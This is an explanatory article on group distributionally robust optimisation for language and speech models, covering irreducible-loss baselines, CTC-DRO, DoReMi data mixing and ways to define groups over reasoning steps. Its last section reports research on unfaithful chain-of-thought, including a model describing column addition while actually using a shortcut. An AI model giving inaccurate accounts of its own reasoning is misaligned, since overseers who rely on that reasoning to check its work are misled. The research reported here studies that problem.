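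The irreducible loss differs even between programming languages. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) estimated it by training 420 models on seven languages and extrapolating the results to unlimited computing power. The estimate was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Python also benefited most from larger models and more data, so a high irreducible loss does not mean that a model has little left to learn. The raw loss is the sum of the irreducible loss and the loss that can still be removed, and the two vary separately. Code as a whole has lower losses than natural language over a wide range of model and data sizes, according to *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025), probably because of its strict syntax and stock constructions.

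### When the highest loss belongs to the wrong group

In an invented example, a model trains on news and reviews. Its loss per token is 4.1 on news, where the irreducible loss is 4.0, and 3.6 on reviews, where the irreducible loss is 3.0. Excess loss is the model's loss minus a baseline. If the baseline is the irreducible loss, the excess loss is 0.1 for news and 0.6 for reviews. Reviews therefore have six times as much room for improvement, although their raw loss is lower.

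The table shows the results of applying Sagawa and colleagues' weight update to both versions of the loss, with a step size of 0.5, equal starting weights and fixed losses.

| Round | Weight of news, raw loss | Weight of news, excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

After ten rounds, news has 92% of the weight under raw loss, and reviews have 92% under excess loss. The two columns mirror each other only because the gap between the groups happens to be 0.5 in both cases.

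Further training does not correct the mistake. The loss on news cannot fall below 4.0, so the loss on reviews could rise from 3.6 to 4.0 before group DRO began to shift weight back. The perplexity on reviews would then rise from 37 to 55, when 20 was possible. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) describes this as group DRO getting stuck on a hard task at the expense of the others.

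The problem is not peculiar to language. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, constructed a case in which the model only has to guess a number, and its loss is the squared error. In the first group the number is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal chances, so even the best guess, 0.5, has an expected loss of 0.25. The model can choose between two guesses:

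| Guess | Loss on the first group | Loss on the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Group DRO selects 0.6, because 0.26 is lower than 0.29. This lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 and raises it on the other by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang proposed minimising the largest excess loss instead, which selects 0.3. A model's excess loss on a group is its loss minus the lowest loss that any allowed model achieves on that group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) points out that group DRO is especially vulnerable to uneven noise because its groups can differ so much.

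### Topics and a baseline for each

Oren and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019, before Sagawa and colleagues had published their results on classifiers. They called their method topic CVaR, after conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in a worst-case fraction of the data. Unlike group DRO, it limits how far the mixture of groups can move from the training mixture. When α is set to 0.2, no topic can count for more than five times its share of the training data. Each update ranks the topics by their average past loss and gives those with the highest losses as much weight as the limit allows. If there were ten equally common topics, the two with the highest losses would each get half the weight. In practice, Oren and colleagues also left every topic at least a tenth of its training share.

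Applying the same limit to individual sentences would reward ungrammatical text. In their toy example, a corpus contains six possible sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. If α is small enough, protecting against every subset of sentences makes all six equally probable, so the model generates the ungrammatical one a sixth of the time. They found ten topics by clustering the training sentences with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that assigns each word to a topic. They then assigned each sentence to the topic with the highest total probability across its words. They chose ten topics because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

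For a sentence x from topic z, the baselined loss is

log p(x | z) − log p_θ(x),

where p(x | z) is the true probability of the sentence within its topic and p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over the topic, this is the KL divergence, so topic CVaR minimises the worst-case KL divergence over the allowed mixtures. Like the allowance for group size, the baseline would make no difference to average training, but in a worst-case objective it affects which topic counts as the worst.

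As a simplified example, suppose news and reviews have no sentences in common, and the model is a perfect mixture that gives news a share w and reviews a share 1 − w. Its loss per sentence on news is then the entropy of news plus ln(1/w), and its loss per sentence on reviews is the entropy of reviews plus ln(1/(1 − w)). With 90% news, average training sets w to 0.9, which adds 0.11 to the loss on news and 2.30 to the loss on reviews. Equalising the excess losses sets w to 0.5 and adds 0.69 to both. Equalising the raw losses makes the ratio of news to reviews equal to the exponential of the entropy gap. If the entropy of a news sentence is 3 higher than that of a review sentence, news gets 95% of the probability, and the loss on reviews is even higher than under average training. A gap of 3 is not large, because entropy adds up over all the words in a sentence.

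The true probabilities are unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimated each topic's entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. This crude model greatly overestimates the entropy, but they needed only the differences between topics. If the estimate is too high by the same amount for every topic, the ranking does not change.

The main experiment combined a fixed set of 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews with increasing amounts of news, up to 4.5 million sentences. A little news helped the ordinary model predict reviews, but its perplexity on them rose sharply once they made up less than 40% of the data. When reviews made up 10%, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity by 5.5 points, undoing about half of the rise from 32 to 43. It did almost as well as a version that used the true source of each sentence instead of the clusters. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points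 on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

The method needed both topics and a baseline. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture of news and reviews, far worse than with average training. With topics but no baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy, and the model did poorly on reviews. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than the ordinary model to typical review remarks about food and service, but the ordinary model did better on review sentences about accidents and addresses, which resemble news.

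### Tests with many languages

Languages are convenient groups because developers usually know which language a text is in, but losses differ between languages for many reasons. Michel and colleagues trained language models on web text in 39 languages, with 55 times as much data for English as for Yorùbá. To estimate the lowest achievable loss for each language, they trained a separate model on that language alone. The table gives the highest perplexity in any language, and the largest and average increases in perplexity over the single-language models.

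| Method | Highest perplexity | Largest increase | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 48.7 | 198% | 128% |
| Group DRO | 35.1 | 287% | 143% |
| Group DRO with baselines | 50.7 | 169% | 127% |
| Lookahead DRO | 55.5 | 192% | 126% |

Group DRO achieved the lowest worst-case perplexity, as it is designed to, but it did so by giving little weight to languages with low entropy. In one of them, its perplexity was almost four times that of the single-language model. Subtracting the baselines reduced the largest increase from 287% to 169%. Whether group DRO succeeded therefore depends on whether the goal is equal perplexity across languages or an equal increase over single-language models. The second goal is easier to defend, because perplexities in different languages are not directly comparable.

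The baselines required 39 additional models. Michel and colleagues also proposed Lookahead DRO, which needs less compute because it uses gradients instead of estimating the floor. It predicts how a small training step on one language would change the loss on every other, then chooses the weights that should give the lowest worst-case loss. If the language with the highest loss has stopped improving, no choice of weights can lower the maximum, and the method spreads them evenly, so languages that can still improve continue to receive training. Lookahead DRO came second to the baselined method on the largest increase and had the best averages.

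In translation, group DRO did worse than ordinary training even when a baseline was subtracted from the losses. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) trained models to translate between English and German, French, Tamil and Turkish. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Group DRO with baselines averaged 23.4 into English and 19.0 out of English, compared with 24.8 and 20.3 for ordinary training that oversampled the languages with less training data.

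Part of the reason is that group DRO minimises only the highest group loss. If one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 on three languages and another has 1.0 on all of them, the second is better under group DRO because its highest loss is lower, although most users would choose the first. Zhou and colleagues also found that multiplying gradients by changing weights interferes with the learning rate, to which translation models are very sensitive. Their method keeps the language proportions within a chosen distance of those in the training data, and resamples the data once per pass instead of scaling the gradients. It averaged 25.1 and 20.7 in the two translation directions, the best result in each.

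### Why longer sequences have higher losses

Two groups of texts can have very different losses even when their words are equally predictable, because the log loss of a text is a sum over its tokens. A text twice as long has roughly twice the loss. Oren and colleagues used the loss of whole sentences, which helps explain why, when they removed the baseline, long news stories received so much weight.

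Losses are usually divided by the number of tokens, but a token can cover more text in one language than in another. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in one language and its translation takes 40 in another, and the model has a total loss of 60 on each. The loss per token is 3.0 in the first language and 1.5 in the second, although the two sentences are equally hard for the model to predict. Group DRO would give more weight to the first language only because its tokens are longer. Dividing by bytes instead avoids the dependence on tokens but makes the loss depend on the character encoding, because the common UTF-8 encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters.

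The clearest test of group DRO with sequence losses comes from speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO* (2025, revised 2026), Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues trained recognisers with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A CTC recogniser divides a recording into short frames and predicts a character or a blank for each one. The transcript is what remains after merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks, so "c-aa-t" and "cc-a-t", where hyphens mark blanks, both become "cat". The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame sequences that produce it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Unlike a generative language model, the recogniser is not autoregressive, so its prediction for one frame does not depend on the characters it has already produced.

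The probability of a frame sequence is the product of one factor per frame. Longer recordings allow more sequences, but the probability of each usually falls faster than their number grows, so the loss usually rises with length. If only one sequence counted and every frame had a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 1.0 for 100 frames and 5.0 for 500. The Spanish recordings in the experiments were often long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best.

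Dividing the loss by length made group DRO perform worse. Bartelds and colleagues trained the speech recogniser MMS on one set of six languages, and the error rate in the worst language was 60.8% with average training and 86.6% with group DRO. Group DRO's rate rose to 91.5% when they divided each loss by the number of frames, and to 170.7% when they divided by the number of characters in the transcript. (The rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the correct transcript's length, so it can exceed 100%.) They explained that dividing the loss also shrinks the gradient, so long recordings, which contain the most information, have less influence on the model. The experiment does not show what would happen if the divided loss set only the group weights and the model trained on the original loss.

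Their own method, CTC-DRO, has two parts. The first draws each batch from a single language and fills it with about the same total duration of audio, roughly 50 seconds, before adding up the losses. The second changes the weight update. Instead of multiplying a group's weight q by exp(η × loss), it multiplies it by

exp( η × loss / (q + s) ),

where s is a smoothing setting, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. A group that already has a large weight gets a smaller increase, so the weights settle where loss / (q + s) is the same for every group. With the raw losses of 4.1 and 3.6 from the news example, the weight of news settles at 0.54 if s is 0.1 and at 0.60 if s is 1, whereas under the original update it keeps approaching 1. Smoothing limits the damage from losses that are not comparable, but it does not reveal which group has more to learn. News still gets the larger weight.

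Bartelds and colleagues tested five sets of six languages with two speech recognisers, MMS and XLS-R, using one hour of training audio per language. They repeated the first two sets with all the available data, for a total of 14 settings. Group DRO increased the worst-language error in seven settings and the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO reduced the worst-language error in every setting and the average error in 13. The table gives the worst-language error rates, in per cent, for four of the settings.

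| Setting | Worst language | Average training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2, MMS, all data | Cantonese | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 |
| Set 2, XLS-R, all data | Cantonese | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |
| Set 3, XLS-R, one hour | Khmer | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Set 5, XLS-R, one hour | Japanese | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |

The first row contains the largest relative increase from group DRO, 57.5%, and the second contains the largest reduction from CTC-DRO, 47.1%. The small gain in the third row did not persist over four random starts, where CTC-DRO was a mean of 1.5 points worse than average training. With 18 languages and the same amount of data for each, CTC-DRO reduced the worst-language error by about 9% for both recognisers.

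The comparison with group DRO is not quite even, because average training also used the length-matched batches and group DRO did not. A further test on set 5 helps separate the effect of the batches from that of the weight update. When Bartelds and colleagues kept the matched batches but removed the smoothing, the worst-language error was 102.1% for MMS and 194.2% for XLS-R, compared with 90.0% and 114.8% for average training. The original weight update therefore did harm even with matched batches, although this version used summed losses, which make each change in the weights larger. Removing the matched batches from the full method while keeping the smoothing also raised the error, from 57.5% to 84.6% for MMS and from 71.5% to 115.2% for XLS-R.

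### When a baseline misleads

Bartelds and colleagues agreed that the ideal loss for group DRO would measure only the excess over the irreducible loss, but they knew of no reliable way to estimate the irreducible part for speech. For text, a developer can get a baseline by training a model on each group, as Michel and colleagues did, or by taking the losses of one ordinary model on all the groups. Zhou and colleagues used one ordinary model, as does DoReMi, a method for choosing pretraining data. Both kinds of baseline can be wrong because they come from trained models.

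An error in estimating the floor does no harm if it is equal across groups, because adding a constant to every loss leaves the group weights unchanged. Suppose that, in the invented example, a bigram model has losses of 4.8 on news and 3.8 on reviews, each 0.8 above the true floor. The excess losses become −0.7 and −0.2, so the excess loss on reviews is still 0.5 higher. But a bigram model might do relatively well on the fixed phrases of news and badly on the looser style of reviews. If its losses were 4.4 and 4.2, the excess losses would be −0.3 and −0.6, and the weight would go to news again.

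A baseline loss can also be too low. When Zhou and colleagues translated TED talks from English, some languages had only a few thousand training sentences. A model that sampled every language equally saw those sentences so often that it fitted them perfectly, which gave these languages unrealistically low baselines. The main model could not match them, so its excess loss looked large and the small languages received too much weight. The average BLEU score was 22.1 without a baseline, 22.2 with one from ordinary training and 21.4 with the one from equal sampling. On the translation data with languages that had more training data, equal sampling gave a better baseline than ordinary training.

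Agarwal and Zhang illustrated the same danger with three models and two groups:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most people would choose C, which is far better than B on group 2 and barely worse on group 1. Group DRO on the raw losses also chooses C. The baselined method first subtracts the lowest loss that any of the models reaches on each group. The largest excess is then 0.5 for B and slightly more for C, so this method chooses B. The baseline for group 1 is model A's loss of zero, even though A is useless on group 2 and its zero might come from overfitting.

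The irreducible loss is uncertain even for the strongest models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses an extrapolated irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for the text in one of its studies, while the lowest loss of any released model in the comparison was 0.638. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, which is 0.089 above the extrapolated irreducible loss and 0.044 above the best model's loss. Its apparent room for improvement is therefore about twice as large with the first baseline as with the second. If this uncertainty differs between groups, it can determine which group appears worst.

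Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, argued that choosing how much to subtract from each group's loss is not a purely technical decision. They call these amounts calibration coefficients and proved that suitable coefficients can make almost any outcome look optimal. Take a model at a local minimum of the average loss for some mixture of the groups, and set each group's coefficient equal to the model's loss on that group. Every calibrated loss is then zero, so a small change to the parameters could lower the maximum only by lowering the loss on every group. That would also lower the average, which is impossible because the model is already at a local minimum. The model is therefore also a local minimum of the calibrated worst-case problem, even if it performs badly on some groups. Choosing the coefficients means deciding which differences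 in performance are acceptable.

If one group's data come from bad cameras, its loss will stay high under any model, and group DRO without baselines will accept large increases in other groups' losses for small reductions in that group's. Subtracting the best loss achievable on each group prevents this, but it can also hide the problem, because a group with poor data gets a high baseline and a model that serves it badly appears to have little room to improve. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommended first training on each vulnerable group separately and checking whether the results are good enough. If they are not, developers should look for the cause, such as too little data or an unsuitable model, before using a worst-case objective.

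## Can group DRO choose the data for pretraining?

A developer with text from web pages, books, code and scientific papers has to decide how much of each to use in pretraining. Some developers set the proportions by judgement, while others train many models on different mixtures and compare them on benchmark tasks. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO instead. It treats each source of text, usually called a domain, as one group. The developer trains a small model with group DRO, then discards the model and uses the group weights from its training to set the proportions for a much larger one.

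Sagawa and colleagues wanted the robust model rather than the weights. Their proof that suitable fixed weights exist for convex losses gives some reason to expect the weights to be useful too. But a language model's loss is not convex, and weights that suit a small model may not suit a large one, so only experiments can show whether the recipe works.

### How DoReMi sets the proportions

The procedure has three steps:

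1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and average the group weights over the whole run.
3. Draw data in those average proportions and train the large model on them in the ordinary way.

The reference model provides the baseline. Oren and colleagues had used a bigram model for this, whereas Xie and colleagues used a network with the same design as the proxy, so the losses of the proxy and reference models are on a similar scale.

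In the second step, every batch contains equal amounts of text from each group, whatever the current weights are. For each token, the algorithm subtracts the reference model's log loss from the proxy's and replaces any negative result with zero. It averages these clipped values over each group's tokens and uses the averages as the losses in Sagawa and colleagues' weight update. It then smooths the rescaled weights:

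weight = 0.999 × rescaled weight + 0.001 / number of groups.

Smoothing keeps a weight from getting so close to zero that it could hardly recover. Finally, the proxy takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1 and did little tuning.

Xie and colleagues clipped negative excess losses to zero because the group DRO update requires non-negative losses, but this means the weights no longer track the average excess loss. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 above the reference model's on one token and 0.5 below it on another. The average excess loss is zero, but the clipped average is 0.25. A group can therefore gain weight because the proxy's loss is higher on some tokens, even if its average loss is no higher than the reference model's.

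### Results on The Pile

The main test used The Pile, a public collection of text in 22 groups, whose creators had chosen its default proportions by rule of thumb. It used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to set the mix for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix averaged 26.6% accuracy on five tests of question answering and word prediction, with one worked example in each prompt. The same model trained on the default mix averaged 20.0%, a difference of 6.5 points before rounding. With the new mix, the model reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, about 2.6 times as fast. The table shows how the share of some groups changed and the large model's average log loss per token on new text.

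| Group | Default share | DoReMi share | Loss, default mix | Loss, DoReMi mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| GitHub code | 4.3% | 1.8% | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% | 1.64 | 1.38 |

On a second dataset, with eight groups, the proportions from the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal proportions. Xie and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using the new proportions to train the next reference model. After the second round, the large model performed as well as one trained on proportions that other developers had tuned on benchmark tasks, including tasks in the evaluation.

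### How a group can improve with less data

The loss fell in all 22 groups of The Pile, including the 13 whose share DoReMi had reduced. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model needs few examples to learn either very predictable text or nearly random text. An untrained model already gives every token a similar probability, which is almost right for nearly random text. Reducing the share of both kinds leaves room for more text in between, and what the model learns from it may also help on other text.

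They illustrated the idea with three sources of text and a vocabulary of three tokens. Source A always produces the same token, source B produces the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and source C produces each with probability one third. A simple model estimates the probabilities for each source separately, starting from a guess of one third for every token. After *n* samples from a source, its expected squared error is

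(nH + D) / (n + 1)²,

where H measures the randomness of the source and D measures the error of the initial guess. For source C, D is zero because the guess is exactly right, so samples only add noise. In a simulation with 500 samples, DoReMi gave the sources weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. Putting these weights into the formula gives the following errors:

| Source | H | D | Error with equal shares | Error with DoReMi's shares |
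|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.000024 | 0.000017 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
| C | 0.67 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0 |

The example proves that a new mix can help every group without any learning carrying over between them. It explains the results on The Pile less convincingly, because real text is never so random that an untrained model predicts it as well as any model could. Scientific preprints improved even though their share of the data fell about thirtyfold, so learning from other groups probably helped a lot.

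### Why the groups keep competing

A large classifier can fit all its training examples, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. This mostly does not happen in pretraining, because part of the loss on text is irreducible and the model usually sees each example only once, so it has little chance to memorise. Even with the DoReMi mix, the 8-billion-parameter model had a log loss of at least 1.35 per token in every group. The number of training steps is also limited, so a larger share for one group means less training on another, and the choice of weights still matters.

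Seeing each example only once also has a disadvantage, because the weights are updated using noisy losses from batches that are never repeated. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that this noise can make the learned weights oscillate strongly. Finding a stable mix by direct optimisation may then require a large part of the pretraining data.

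Memorisation can return when a small group gets a large share of the training mix. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mix with 40% code when code makes up only 5% of the available text. If the training run uses as many tokens as the whole dataset contains, the model trains on each piece of code eight times. They limit repetition to four passes, citing earlier evidence that this does almost no harm. DoReMi's weight update has no such limit and does not account for how much text a group contains.

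### How much depends on the small models

Xie and colleagues also set the mix for the 8-billion-parameter model using small models of other sizes.

| Size of reference model and proxy | Accuracy of the large model | Average log loss of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mix) | 20.03% | 1.64 |
| 70 million | 21.11% | 1.53 |
| 150 million | 22.51% | 1.52 |
| 280 million | 26.56% | 1.40 |
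| 1 billion | 22.35% | 1.54 |

The mixes chosen with all four model sizes beat the default mix, but the well-known gain of 6.5 points comes from the best of them. The others gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points. The proportions also varied with model size. Pile-CC's share fell from 61% with 280-million-parameter models to 12% with 1-billion-parameter models, while the share of medical paper abstracts rose from 1% to 15%. The largest share in the 1-billion-parameter mix, 33%, went to OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages. Xie and colleagues thought that there might be several locally optimal mixes.

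The larger proxy was also a poor language model. Its average log loss was 2.02, compared with 1.87 for a model of the same size trained on the default mix and 1.83 for one trained on the mix the proxy produced. Xie and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the proxy reweights the loss, while the final model resamples the data, and they suggested a version of group DRO that resamples. Suppose Pile-CC has a weight of 61%. With reweighting, a batch of 512 examples still contains only about 23 from Pile-CC, and their loss is scaled up, whereas resampling supplies about 310. Both methods give the same average gradient for a given model, but reweighting makes the gradients noisier.

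They also tested whether both parts of the excess loss were necessary, using 280-million-parameter models throughout. The average log loss was 2.32 with the default mix and 2.13 with DoReMi. It rose to 2.62 when the weights depended only on the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest text, and to 4.18 when they depended only on the reference model's loss, which favours the easiest. Favouring the hardest text even raised the highest loss in any group, from 2.39 to 2.66.

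### What other researchers found

Several teams have compared DoReMi with their own methods. *DoGE* (Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2023) gives a group more weight when training on it should lower the average loss across all groups. It estimates this by comparing the group's gradient with the sum of all the groups' gradients. If the two point in a similar direction, a step that helps this group should help the others too. The method requires one proxy model and no reference model.

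Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, adjust the mix while the final model trains, so they need no small models. Their method, ADO, fits a curve to each group's past losses to estimate the irreducible loss and how quickly the rest is falling. In RegMix, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) train 512 tiny models on random mixtures and use regression to predict which mix will give the lowest loss on web pages. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes DoGraph, which, like ADO, adapts the mix during training.

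The table gives average accuracy on benchmark tasks, in per cent. The tasks differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Rival method | Model | Simple mix | DoReMi | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoGE | 684 million parameters | 50.6 (equal shares) | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| ADO | 1.3 billion | 58.5 (shares by token count) | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| RegMix | 1 billion | 46.8 (web pages only) | 46.8 | 47.3 |
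| DoGraph | GPT-2 Medium | 35.4 (equal shares) | 36.5 | 37.9 |

DoReMi does better than equal shares in two rows, but no better than the simple mixes in the other two. The differences are small, and all four comparisons come from teams proposing a rival method. Liu and colleagues also had to rescale DoReMi's published proportions because only 17 of The Pile's 22 groups were still available, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Still, their test suggests that much of DoReMi's benefit on The Pile came from using more web text. A model trained only on Pile-CC did as well as one trained on the DoReMi mix, and both beat the default proportions, which scored 45.1%. RegMix used about a tenth as much computation as DoReMi to find its mix.

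The DoReMi figure in the first row comes from small models trained for 50,000 steps. With 10,000 steps, the number DoGE used, DoReMi's accuracy was 49.8%, lower than with equal shares. The proportions changed by an average of eight percentage points per group between the two runs. Xie and colleagues had seen some weights start high and fall quickly, so the average over a run depends on its length.

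Fan and colleagues also reported perplexities for each group, so the models can be compared on something closer to group DRO's objective. The longer DoReMi run had the lowest worst-case perplexity, 42.6, compared with 44.6 for DoGE and 49.1 for equal shares. But the group with the highest perplexity may not have the most room for improvement. If the baseline for each group is the lowest loss that any of the four models reached on it, the largest excess loss was 0.09 for DoGE, 0.15 for the longer DoReMi run and 0.17 for equal shares.

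These perplexities also raise a question about the original results. When the groups have equal shares, the perplexities correspond to log losses from 1.4 for code to 3.9 for web pages. Xie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the default mix, had losses between 1.58 and 1.71 in all 22 groups, which include computer-generated mathematics problems, code and old novels. The models and tokenizers differ, but losses would normally vary much more across such different kinds of text.

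*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest failures, in models with 160 million parameters trained on six combinations of groups. Compared with equal shares, DoReMi lowered average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. Both large increases came from mixtures of GitHub code with web text. None of the other existing methods the paper tested beat equal shares every time either.

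Chen, Hu and colleagues traced the differences partly to assumptions about how groups affect one another. They describe each method by a table of numbers A, where Aᵢⱼ measures how much training on group *j* lowers the loss on group *i*. In DoReMi's table, every entry is zero except those for a group's effect on itself. If web text helps the model with Wikipedia, Wikipedia's excess loss falls and so it gains less weight, but web text gains no weight for helping. Transfer between groups may explain much of DoReMi's success on The Pile, but the weight update cannot favour groups because they help others.

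### Methods in use in 2026

DoReMi is still a common point of comparison. *CausalMix* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *GEM* (2026) applies it to new groupings of the data. In *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework that includes several mixing methods, DoReMi had the lowest overall perplexity after training on 6 billion tokens. After 30 billion, it did worse than ODM, a method that treats the choice of group as a bandit problem. ODM had lower perplexity in six of the seven groups. Both methods scored about 26% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, so the accuracy results are little help in judging which mix is better.

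Chen, Murray and colleagues developed their mixing method for the Olmo 3 models. It aims for the lowest average loss instead of the lowest worst-case loss. For *m* groups, they recommend training at least 3(*m* + 1) small models on different mixes, or 75 models for 24 groups. They then fit a formula that predicts the loss on each of 52 tasks from the proportions of the groups in the mix, and choose the mix with the lowest predicted average. A penalty keeps the mix close to the natural proportions of the data. They did not test DoReMi, but noted that mixing by regression is generally considered simpler to implement.

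The choice between these methods depends partly on the goal. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DoReMi uses only how well the proxy learns each training group and needs no validation data. This avoids tailoring the mix to particular benchmarks, but some groups of training text may matter little for anything users want. Optimising the average over tasks is more direct, but a good average can hide poor results on one task.

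*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) kept the worst-case objective but applied it to tasks instead of training text. It has one set of weights for the tasks and another for the sources of training data. Every 100 steps, it gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly, then to the sources whose gradients should help those tasks. It measures improvement as the fall in a task's loss over one step, divided by the current loss, so it needs no reference model. However, dividing by the loss does not remove the irreducible part. A task that cannot improve any further has a rate of zero, so the method gives it more weight even though this does not help it.

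A 125-million-parameter model trained with GRAPE averaged 44.2% on six reasoning tasks, compared with 40.9% for equal shares, 41.0% for RegMix and 42.5% for DoGE. The comparison did not include DoReMi. At 700 million parameters, GRAPE's lead over equal shares fell from 3.3 points to 1.5. GRAPE spread the weight over several tasks when training the smaller model, but late in training the larger one, it put most of the weight on a single hard task.

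## What is a group when the output is free text or a series of steps?

Pretraining data can be grouped by source, because developers know whether a text came from a code archive or a collection of books. These groups help little against spurious correlations, which can occur within any source. Sagawa and colleagues formed their four or six groups by combining each label with an attribute they already suspected of being spuriously correlated with it. Essays and step-by-step solutions have no short list of labels to combine in this way. Many different answers may be right, and an irrelevant feature can mislead the model at any step.

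### How quickly the groups multiply

The most literal extension would treat every possible text as a label. Almost every training example would form its own group, and the worst-group loss would be the loss on the hardest example. Training would prioritise the strangest texts, as Oren and colleagues warned.

Developers can instead leave out the label and group texts by attribute alone. *RobustDebias* (2026), a method for reducing social bias in language models, puts sentences with gendered language in one group and sentences with religious terms in another. But the label mattered in Waterbirds. Without it, the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 56 waterbirds on land would form a single group. A model that used only the background would classify 98.4% of that group correctly, and the average would hide the model's failure on the waterbirds.

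When the output is a series of steps, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a developer might have a million worked solutions of ten steps each. Five yes-or-no attributes could mislead the model at each step, such as whether the step contains a round number or repeats a phrase from the question. One step then has 2⁵ = 32 combinations of attributes, and each further step multiplies the number by 32. Ten steps have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, so most of them would have no examples in the data.

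| Steps considered together | Number of groups | Average examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31,250 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 977 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 31 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0000000009 |

With four steps, there are already more groups than solutions. Because real attributes are rarely split evenly, many groups would be empty well before that point. Even 1,024 groups would be hard to train on. In Sagawa and colleagues' proof for convex losses, going from 4 groups to 1,024 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 330,000, or by 1,280 with Zhang and colleagues' improved algorithm.

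The developer could treat the 50 attributes separately, which would give 100 large, overlapping groups. But this would miss a shortcut that appears only when several attributes occur together, and someone would still have to record 50 million attribute values. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the steps, so the values change from one rollout to the next and nobody can record them in advance.

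### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

Grouping by the question and the final answer would avoid the counting problem, but bad steps often lead to correct answers, and this grouping would miss them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests on hard competition mathematics in which models occasionally made nonsensical leaps and still gave the correct solution. Some shortcuts don't appear in the text. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of that size, but it described its method as ordinary column addition with carrying. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, gives similar cases in which a model links a subject directly to the final answer and skips the fact that should connect them.

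Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, reproduced the effect in very small models. Each training example has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, in arithmetic that wraps around after 96. For instance, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which becomes 96. They replaced the first number in some intermediate steps with a random one but kept the correct answer, and also corrupted some problems. After training, they altered the intermediate step the model wrote and checked whether its answer changed.

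When few of the training steps were corrupt, altering a step changed the answer to match. Above a certain level of noise, altering a step barely affected the answer, because the model had learned to compute the answer directly from the problem. It could then write a wrong step and a right answer. Grouping by final answer puts these cases together with those where both are right. Separating them by whether each step and the answer are right takes four groups for one step and 2,048 for ten, and even then the model may not have used a correct step to reach its answer.

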